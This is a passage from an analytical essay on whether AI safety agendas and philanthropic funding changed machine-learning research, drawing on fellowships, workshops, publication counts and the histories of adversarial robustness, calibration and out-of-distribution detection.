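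The gap between research and fellowship was even longer for Hendrycks, who published his baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2016 and received the fellowship in May 2020, as a second-year doctoral student. His profile in the 2020 class already describes research on unforeseen out-of-distribution situations and on measuring how well a model's behaviour matches human values, so the fellowship did not introduce him to either subject.

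The fellowship may have affected how he spent his time. In 2021 he published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which acknowledges the fellowship. Doctoral students rarely spend months writing an agenda, since it yields no experimental results, and a student who depended on a supervisor's grant for a particular project would have had more trouble justifying it. But his supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt, co-authored both agendas and probably needed little persuading. Steinhardt also had his own safety funding. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 from Open Philanthropy for students to work on robustness, value learning and related topics.

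Of these four, Dietterich is the strongest example of a researcher taking up a new question, though even he was building on his earlier work. The others had chosen their general subject before most of the money arrived. This comparison is less likely to include researchers who changed fields because of a grant, because it starts with people who became prominent enough to have public profiles.

### Workshops under the label

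Steinhardt organised a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, the same week that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Future of Life Institute supported the workshop.

The participants discussed how to estimate cause and effect from medical data, how to defend classifiers against attacks on their training and test data, and how to prove that a learned policy follows rules about what must happen over time. They also discussed hiring a "red team" to corrupt data. These topics came from different literatures, and Dietterich thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around them. The next day, he gave the keynote at the same conference's Workshop on Anomaly Detection, which still used the older name instead of the safety label.

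Later workshops took their structure from the agendas. The 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations was called "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance", after the three headings used by DeepMind's safety team. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 used the four areas of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and Hendrycks was one of its organisers. Organisers of safety workshops had clearly adopted the categories. Their adoption is weaker evidence about the submissions, since a researcher can send a workshop a paper that was already finished or under review elsewhere.

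Counting events doesn't help much either. The Future of Life Institute credited its 2015 grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop count includes every workshop in which a grantee took part, so one grantee who went to many could raise it considerably.

### Governments and companies

The label also reached the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science. One of its programme directors contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell then argued for including language similar to the Future of Life Institute's in an NSF call for research on systems that monitor themselves. This is a rare case of a fairly well-documented path from a safety document to a government call, though it doesn't show how the call changed anyone's research.

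A programme with safety in its name came much later, when NSF posted the call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) on 27 February 2023, with deadlines that May and the following January. On 31 October 2023, NSF (2023) announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported would go to 11 projects. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the programme as a whole. The average award was nearly $1 million, several times the size of the 2015 grants. None of this money could have influenced research before 2023. The awards are better evidence that a philanthropic funder eventually got a government agency to adopt its subject than that the agendas redirected work when they appeared.

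Governments were meanwhile funding work on the same technical problems under other names. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to keep vehicles and other machines that use machine learning operating within safe limits. In 2019 it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception to defend models against adversarial inputs. Armies that use image recognition have reason to worry that an enemy could fool the software. Open Philanthropy wondered whether publicity around the 2015 grants had contributed to DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI, but had no specific information that it had.

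| Programme | Period | Sum | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | $6.5 million | 37 projects, many outside machine learning |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship | 2019–2022 | $7.5 million | 33 doctoral students |
| Robustness grants listed above | around 2021 | $3.1 million | 7 researchers |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $10.9 million | 11 projects |
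| DARPA's AI Next campaign | from 2018 | over $2 billion | Military AI research of many kinds |

The last row is not directly comparable, because DARPA announced AI Next as a campaign across many new and existing programmes, and robustness and security were only two of its aims. But if 5% of its funding went to robustness, that would be $100 million, while the first three rows total about $17 million over a longer period.

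Companies had their own reasons to fund robustness research. A speech recogniser that fails on accents loses customers, and a self-driving car that misses a truck can kill its passengers. Few firms publish what they spend on preventing such failures, so an exact comparison with safety funding isn't possible. But companies did compete with safety funders for students, who could work on robustness in industry instead. At least four of the ten fellows in Open Philanthropy's 2020 class had already spent time in research groups at Google or Facebook.

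### How much money does it take to change a scientist's topic?

The best evidence comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes his comparison of applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose odds of funding differed for budget reasons unrelated to their research. This separates the effect of the money from the tendency of better scientists to win more grants. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the announced topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

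Myers also measured how similar each funding call's topic was to a scientist's earlier publications. He then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to infer how much money would make up for a less familiar topic. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. The abstract of his 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead reported that a shift of one standard deviation, which he called qualitatively small, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

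Familiarity with a topic affected whether scientists applied for funding far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect on applying was about 100 times as large for scientists whose work was among the 1% most similar to a funding call as for those at the 80th percentile. A funder that announces a topic will therefore get applications mostly from people who already work on it. This closely fits the robustness grants, and it would lead many applicants to rename their work even if all of them were sincere.

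By Myers's estimate, the whole $3.1 million for robustness would not have been enough to shift one established medical scientist's research by 30%. His estimate is probably too high for machine learning. A biologist may need new animals, equipment and trained staff to change topics, while a doctoral student who switches from image accuracy to anomaly detection can keep the same software and most of the same skills. Students have also invested less in a speciality. Myers studied scientists who had already published, so his estimate fits Madry or Dietterich better than a first-year fellow.

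The effects Myers measured faded after about the length of an Open Philanthropy fellowship, so a fellow's papers during the award can't show whether the change outlasts it. But a high switching cost doesn't make targeted funding a mistake. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants.

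"Nanotechnology" is a comparable label to "safety". Once governments created budgets for nanotechnology around 2000, chemists and materials scientists could apply the term to much of their existing work on very small structures. Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of Emerging Science and Technology*, argue that besides repackaging research, such terms attract resources that can build a new field, and scientists who use them have to explain what their work is for. A project that was at first only renamed could later change because its new colleagues, reviewers and funders expected something different.

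The same could have happened with AI safety, but the conditions differed. Nanotechnology had government budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, enough to build and staff laboratories. It was also a flattering label. In 2015, "AI safety" could make machine-learning researchers look as if they worried about killer robots, so they needed some conviction to adopt the term. They needed much less by the time 397 students applied for four fellowships.

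## What do counts of publications show?

All the published counts show safety research growing after 2016, but they differ on how much there was. For the years up to 2022, estimates range from about 0.7% of papers at leading conferences to about 2% of all AI articles. Part of the gap arises because the counts cover different sets of papers. Much of the rest depends on whether they include robustness, calibration and similar problems, which the agendas relabeled as safety research.

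### Broad counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety research, which covers work on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that about 30,000 such articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research, and that output grew by 315% over the period.

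ETO's definition of safety research includes work on robustness, distribution shift, biased data, explaining a model's decisions, and testing finished systems. It usually leaves out research agendas and work that uses AI to catch network intruders, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count, and neither would much of the cybersecurity work that the 2021 agenda listed under systemic safety.

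Staff at Georgetown labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. It trained a classifier on the rules' guesses and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its collection. Most of the rules looked for keywords, but ETO also mentions publication year as a clue. If a rule based on the year survived, the classifier may have learned that newer articles are more likely to be about safety, and some of the measured growth would come from the method.

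ETO treats its figures as estimates. Its update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2% of AI research. This period shares five of its six years with the earlier one, so the steady percentage is weak evidence about the trend. It is consistent with safety research having grown mostly because AI research did.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. They drew keywords from DeepMind's safety framework, the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues, and Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship topics. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword. After reading titles and samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less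 than 1% of AI research.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Adversarial examples |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) | 2 | 5,004 | Making neural networks easier to understand |
| Reward learning (inferring what people want) | 3 | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

The totals include some irrelevant papers. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of papers in the largest robustness cluster relevant to safety, but only 68% in the largest reward-learning cluster. They found reward learning an awkward fit because much of that research seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to their users.

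One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, makes up most of the robustness total. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, grow slowly from about 2015 and grow rapidly from around 2017. Researchers had been studying attacks on spam filters since at least 2004, so that older work is presumably elsewhere on the map. The rapid growth began a year after the 2016 agenda, which is consistent with the agenda having had an effect. But it also began about three years after Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues published the two papers these clusters cite most.

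*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears elsewhere on the map, in a cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI. It is the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Because the clusters are based on citations, the agenda seems to have had closer ties to general discussion of AI risk than to research on adversarial defences. Robustness researchers may still have read it, or cited it but less often than they cited each other.

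In an earlier count, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for eleven topics in the years up to 2019, refining their queries until about 90% of the results were relevant. They found that research increased significantly from 2015. Interpretability contributed most to the growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. They attributed the rise of these and other fast-growing topics mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics, but did not test this explanation.

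Their results include a lot of work with no obvious connection to the agendas. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers in their results than any other journal. "Fuzzy systems", an older family of methods that reason with degrees of truth, appeared as a keyword 929 times. People wanted to understand such systems' decisions long before anyone wrote a safety agenda.

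The choice of search terms can make a topic look large or small. Toner and Acharya did not search for "distributional shift" because researchers use the term across so much of machine learning. Juric and colleagues searched for it and placed it among their low-volume topics. A query narrow enough that 90% of its results are relevant will probably miss many papers that discuss the same problem under the name "covariate shift" or "domain adaptation".

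### Narrow counts

In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onward. The model put each paper into one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The researchers counted only the first class as safety.

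| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as safety | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 114 |
| All papers accepted | 2,701 | 3,669 | 4,674 | 4,998 | 16,042 |
| Safety's share | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Unlike a raw count, these shares account for the growth of the conferences. Accepted papers increased by 85% between 2019 and 2022, while safety papers increased more than fivefold. At its 2019 share, safety would have had about 17 papers in 2022 instead of 48. But the model counted only nine safety papers in 2019, so a few borderline decisions could change the comparison a great deal. If it had counted nine more, safety's share that year would have doubled, and most of the later growth would disappear.

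Most of the growth in this count came after the period of the agendas. Papers from 2019 to 2022 make up only 5% of the 2,328 safety papers found through 2026. The yearly number rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, when chatbots based on large language models were already widely used.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. It applied a similar definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including some conferences on language processing and AI ethics. A language model first kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, then dropped those that treated the concern as a side note. By Silva's figures, there were 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, which is also 0.7% of the total for those years.

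The two results support each other less than they seem to. Both projects used nearly the same four classes and language models from the same family, and all three conferences in the first count are also in Silva's. Both counts also omit workshops, preprints such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and blog posts, where people worried about advanced AI published much of their work.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used another standard to select the 383 papers in their review, including robustness research but taking each paper's stated motivation into account. Their keyword search would also miss a calibration paper with no mention of safety, robustness or alignment in its title, abstract or keywords.

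These definitions would treat Vera's hypothetical X-ray detector differently. ETO would count it as safety even if she had never heard of a safety agenda, because ETO classifies papers by topic, not by the author's motive. Both conference classifications would probably put it under reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh might include it, but only if she presented it as a contribution to safe AI. The broad count therefore can't distinguish redirected research from research that would have happened anyway, while the narrow counts exclude most of the relabeled problems from the start.

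### How many papers change class?

Comparing the sizes of the reliability and safety classes in the same set of papers would show how much the total depends on the definition. Silva provides a partial version of this by comparing two classifications of the same papers.

The other classification comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model check the results. According to Silva, they follow the broad definition of safety in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which includes robustness and uncertainty. Silva found 4,317 of their papers in the overlapping data. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these as safety, and Silva's model sorted those 1,882 as follows.

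| Class under the narrow definition | Share | Papers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

For every 100 papers that remained in the safety class, about 113 moved to reliability, so including reliability would more than double the number of safety papers in this sample. Nearly a third of the papers moved to general machine learning. Silva explains that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where the word describes a cautious way of estimating rewards. A broad count can therefore include papers about neither the old reliability problems nor the newer worries about advanced AI.

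The ratio was probably higher in the years of the agendas. The sample runs to 2025, by which time research on large language models, much of which counts as safety under the narrow definition, had become far more common. The sample also includes a reliability paper only if it contained one of Roytburg and Miller's keywords, so it misses many that didn't use safety vocabulary. The table also uses Silva's first pass, which classified papers as safety generously. The second pass removed 31% of all the papers classified as safety in the first, though Silva doesn't report how many of the removed papers were in this sample.

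### Two rankings for the same years

The two narrow classifications also differ on which topics safety researchers studied most. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But in Silva's data, interpretability and related work made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020, while a group of topics that included all the adversarial research made up less than a fifth.

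The most likely explanation is Silva's rule for classifying adversarial attacks. Attacks on large language models or AI agents count as safety research, while attacks on narrow image classifiers count as reliability research. Much of the adversarial research in 2020 was still about images, so the rule excludes it from the safety count. The standard for interpretability is looser. A study counts as safety research if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it uses a toy model.

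The three-conference classification seems to have included more of the older robustness work. It has 298 papers on adversarial robustness, while Silva found 127 despite covering more than three times as many conferences. The difference in years may explain part of the gap, since the three-conference data begin a year earlier and include 2026.

The disagreement also involves very few papers. Silva's 55.9% is 19 of 34 papers, and Silva warns that shares based on fewer than 50 papers are unstable. Moving 20 papers on attacks against image classifiers from reliability to safety would have put adversarial robustness ahead. The safety class at the three conferences contained 105 papers for 2020 to 2022, while Toner and Acharya's largest cluster alone had 4,406 papers on adversarial examples. Both rankings therefore leave out nearly all the research on adversarial robustness and are poor guides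 to what most people in that field were doing.

### Who wrote the papers?

The three-conference project also checked authors' affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to an entry on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. Papers with a connection increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

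Open Philanthropy was the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10. A connection to the list does not always mean safety funding, because the list includes large AI companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose employees may have written a paper as part of their ordinary work. The project also estimated that it missed about 10% of affiliations. The figure for 2019 is based on so few papers that one more or one fewer would change it by 11 percentage points.

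The share may have fallen because the safety funders succeeded in their aim of getting outsiders interested. It could also have fallen because outsiders took up these problems when companies were selling chatbots that misbehaved. Acknowledgments don't show which explanation is right, since a researcher who changed topic after reading a research agenda would have no funder to thank.

Data by country are another rough check on the effect of funding. ETO lists the ten countries with the most safety articles between 2019 and 2024. Output grew slowest in the United States, by 66%, compared with 365% in China and 1,481% in India. The Open Philanthropy robustness grants described earlier, from around 2021, all went to researchers at American universities. If such grants had been the main cause of growth, American output would probably have grown faster. But the United States started from a much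 larger base, and these figures don't show how quickly each country's AI research grew overall.

### Comparing topics before and after an agenda

To test whether an agenda caused its topics to grow, a researcher could compare their growth before and after the agenda appeared with that of similar topics it left out. Growth in the omitted topics would show roughly how much to expect from the expansion of machine learning alone.

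Juric and colleagues searched for publications on three of the five main problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: safe exploration, distribution shift and reward hacking. All three still had few publications in 2019, although safe exploration was growing strongly. Interpretability and adversarial robustness, which were not among the five, had become much larger topics. This crude comparison is slight evidence against the idea that the paper's agenda drove the growth of the whole field.

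But these topics were too different for a fair test. Research on adversarial examples had produced a string of striking results, and DeepMind added adversaries to its own safety categories in 2017. Toner and Acharya suggest that interpretability research may have been accelerated by the European Union's 2016 privacy regulation, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

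A better test would match each topic with one of similar size and kind. Safe exploration could be paired with another problem in reinforcement learning, such as learning from fewer trials, and distribution shift with learning from mislabelled data. Suppose the results for one pair looked like this, with invented numbers:

| Topic | Share of papers, 2013–2015 | Share of papers, 2017–2019 | Growth |
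|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 0.10% | 0.30% | 3 times |
| Comparison topic | 0.20% | 0.40% | 2 times |

If safe exploration had only doubled, like the comparison topic, it would have reached 0.20%. The estimated effect of the agenda is the remaining 0.10 percentage points, a third of the later total. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two topics would have grown at the same rate without the agenda.

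That assumption could easily fail, because people who write agendas notice which problems are becoming important and may choose topics that were about to grow anyway. A researcher could check whether the paired topics had been growing at similar rates for several years before 2016. If safe exploration was already growing faster in 2014, the agenda can't fully explain the difference.

Renaming could also distort the result. If authors began to use the phrase "safe exploration" for work they had previously called something else, a keyword search would show growth. To prevent this, the researcher could delete every mention of safety from the abstracts and have people sort the papers by technical problem without knowing the publication dates.

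Researchers moving between topics can also distort the comparison. If a student leaves the comparison topic to work on safe exploration, the comparison topic loses a paper and safe exploration gains one, which exaggerates the effect. Using several comparison topics, including some less closely related to safe exploration, would reduce this problem, but those topics are also less likely to share the same underlying trend.

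With only five topics, chance could greatly affect the result. The researcher could list perhaps 40 comparable topics, draw many random sets of five and calculate how fast each set grew. If the agenda's five grew faster than 95% of the random sets, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If they ranked in the middle, the agenda probably had no large effect on the number of papers.

The test would be harder to run for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It appeared in September 2021, little more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the field changed direction. A project can easily take that long to get from an idea to a conference. The paper also covers so much of reliability research that similar topics outside it would be difficult to find.

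Even a well-run count of publications would measure only how much research each topic attracted. The 2021 agenda called for researchers on adversarial robustness to move from tiny changes in pixels to larger and less predictable attacks. If they had all done so, their questions would have changed, but the number of robustness papers could have stayed the same. To detect that change, a study would have to count papers on the two kinds of attack separately, using categories fixed before seeing the results.

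## Which lines of research would have happened anyway?

The histories of individual methods offer clues about whether researchers would have written the same papers without a safety agenda, which publication counts can't show. If a topic was already growing before June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* didn't start that growth. If the founders of a line of research gave another motive and had other funders, they probably didn't need the safety label. If several groups published similar results within a few months, removing any one of them would have delayed the result only slightly.

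These clues can mislead. Researchers sometimes state the motive that reviewers expect. Two groups that publish similar work at about the same time may have read the same research agenda, so the timing is better evidence that the work would have happened anyway if one group had no tie to people worried about advanced AI.

### Adversarial robustness

One of the best-known defences of the period came from MIT. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

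min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss that training minimises and θ the network's parameters. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner part finds the most harmful allowed change to each image, and the outer part finds the parameters that do best against those changes.

The inner search repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. On small colour photographs, the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. During training the attack took seven steps of size 2, and any value that went past the limit returned to it. Because such a search could easily get stuck on weak attacks, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They reached similar losses almost every time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would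 do much better.

An ordinary network read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. With the new training, accuracy on digits was 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. On photographs from ten categories, accuracy under attack was 45.8%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same category.

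There is little sign that this work depended on a safety agenda. Mądry and colleagues gave self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as their reasons, and they did not cite *Concrete Problems*. The US National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation funded them about four years before Open Philanthropy made its robustness grants. They credited two papers from 2015 with a version of the same min-max problem and traced the general idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it from 1939.

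The earlier attempts did leave room for improvement. One of the 2015 papers reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could shift every pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can shift pixels by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey. The 70% figure therefore reflected a weak attack.

Weak tests remained common. The organisers of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations accepted a dozen papers with defences or detectors for adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences that were said to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of them worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient.

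For example, some defences first clean up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, an attacker can run the image through that step and then calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. With this trick and two others, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Mądry's training method held up, with 47% accuracy on the photographs.

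In 2018, Carlini and Wagner were breaking other people's defences, as security researchers normally do. Carlini later helped write the 2021 agenda, and Wagner received one of the robustness grants.

Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs. One was by Aditi Raghunathan, whose adviser, Percy Liang, had safety funding, and the other was by Aman Sinha and colleagues. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University had posted a third approach with proofs in November 2017. The mathematics differed, but research on provable defences would clearly have continued without Raghunathan's contribution.

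Some researchers within the field also argued that it was studying the wrong attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by no more than a small mathematical distance. Gilmer's co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had helped make such attacks popular.

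Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needs a change nobody can detect. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter without bothering viewers, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The usual measure of distance between images also poorly reflects what people notice, since moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change.

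The survey by Gilmer and colleagues weakens the evidence from stated motives. The papers they criticised cited security as the motivation, yet they knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system. For some of these researchers, "security" may have been as loose a description of the work as "safety" was for others. Public datasets and a single score to compete on were probably a large part of the attraction, and would have drawn people in under either label.

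*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* repeated the call for larger and less predictable attacks in 2021, but the standard rules persisted. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that began in 2020, used the same limit of 8 steps out of 255 for its best-known list. Even Hendrycks and his co-authors kept to small shifts in their PixMix paper in December 2021.

Some exceptions came from people close to the agendas. In 2019 Daniel Kang, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others tested image classifiers against attacks that were not used in training, including artificial fog and snow. This is modest evidence that the agendas redirected research. The larger shift came in 2023, when researchers began attacking chatbots with strings of text that could take any form. A researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks had co-founded, co-wrote a prominent paper on such attacks. But chatbots were by then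 in wide use, and a limit on pixel changes made no sense for text, so the agenda was probably a minor cause.

Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems. If so, safety funders who entered this area added to a field that already had too many researchers.

### Calibration

The standard correction for overconfident neural networks has even less connection to safety agendas. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on classifying photographs into 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the old one.

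Guo and colleagues suggested an explanation for overconfidence in large networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their experiments, this late phase of training lowered the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the network's probabilities less reliable, which a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed.

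Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence by dividing all its raw scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. If the scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 0, the unscaled network gives "cat" a probability of 87%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 67%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose T using examples kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second.

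The table gives the expected calibration error of the 110-layer network after several corrections. For 100 categories, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and it fits the held-out examples so closely that it fails on new ones.

| Correction | Numbers to fit | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.3% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.5% |

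Guo and colleagues had practical reasons for the work. A car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera system has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic program should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. They thanked the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and did not cite *Concrete Problems*. Their short review of related work cites Hendrycks and Gimpel, as well as one paper Volodymyr Kuleshov wrote with Percy Liang and another he wrote with Stefano Ermon. Liang and Ermon were both 2015 safety grantees. Temperature scaling doesn't build on any of these three papers.

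Temperature scaling, the method Guo and others used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), builds on Platt scaling, which was already more than fifteen years old. Geoffrey Hinton and others had also used temperatures in 2015 to train small networks to imitate large ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) came out in June 2017, the same month as Guo's paper, and used temperature scaling to make unfamiliar images easier to detect. The two groups may have known of each other's work, but someone else would soon have found such a simple correction.

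Researchers outside the safety community had also studied the harder problem of calibration under data shift before it appeared in the 2021 agenda. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a large 2019 comparison that found that accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data shift. Temperature scaling itself remains a research topic. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), for example, studies its basic mathematical properties.

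### Out-of-distribution detection

In one of the founding papers on out-of-distribution detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the 2016 safety agenda and proposed using a classifier's confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs. Their method needs no extra training and takes one line of code.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their simple baseline on photographs, film reviews, newsgroup posts, tweets and recorded speech. They also built a more elaborate detector, which learned from artificially distorted recordings. In one set of speech tests, the baseline scored a familiar recording above an unfamiliar one 80% of the time on average, and the new detector did so 97% of the time. They presented this result partly to show that others could beat the baseline, and they listed datasets and measures for those who wanted to try.

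That invitation probably mattered more than the method. Salehi and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, credit the paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection". They add that earlier researchers had often tested anomaly detectors for deep networks on poor or private datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public ones, so other laboratories could easily compare results. Researchers in open-set recognition were adjusting the same probabilities for a similar purpose at about that time, so someone would soon have found the signal, but it is less certain that they would have turned it into a shared test.

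Work on uncertainty in deep networks had started earlier. In 2015 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed running one network many times with random parts switched off and treating disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, December 2016) proposed a simpler method, which was to train several networks, typically five, from different random starting points and average their predicted probabilities.

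The networks in an ensemble tend to make the same predictions on familiar images and different ones on unfamiliar images. Suppose five digit classifiers are given a picture of a shoe. Each assigns 90% probability to one digit, but two predict 3 and the others predict 5, 8 and 9. If each spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the other nine digits, the average probability for 3 is only about 37%, compared with 90% for the top prediction from any single network.

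Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who invented deep ensembles, were not independent of the safety agenda. They worked at DeepMind, which had a safety team, and they warned that overconfident mistakes "can be harmful or offensive", words that also appear in *Concrete Problems*, so they had very probably read it. However, the uses they gave were ordinary ones such as weather forecasting and medical diagnosis, and they presented the method mainly as a less computationally demanding alternative to the methods of Gal, Ghahramani and other Bayesian statisticians. The competition between these approaches would have existed without the safety agenda.

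Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure. They showed a finished classifier a large, varied collection of unrelated images and penalised it for favouring any category. With ten categories, the ideal answer to an unrelated image is 10% for each. They minimised

loss on familiar images + λ × (distance from equal probabilities on the outliers)

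with λ set to 0.5 for photographs. The outliers used in training were different from those in the test, and the lesson carried over surprisingly well. A classifier of house numbers that had practised on ordinary photographs also learned to flag emojis.

The next table gives the rate of false alarms on familiar images when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar images | Baseline | With Outlier Exposure |
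|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Photographs, 200 categories | 66.3% | 14.0% |

In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using such detectors to find new astronomical phenomena, unknown diseases and failing sensors, but didn't mention advanced AI. This is the opposite of adopting a safety label for show, since Hendrycks was one of the people who cared most about the label.

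Several groups were slightly ahead of Hendrycks and colleagues or close behind them. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), by Kimin Lee and colleagues, had already trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, which a second network generated. Hendrycks and colleagues reused that paper's penalty and listed four other attempts to lower confidence on unusual inputs. Their main finding was that real images from the internet worked better than carefully made artificial ones. This was a useful but small step, and another group would probably have taken it within a year or so.

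### Benchmarks for distribution shift

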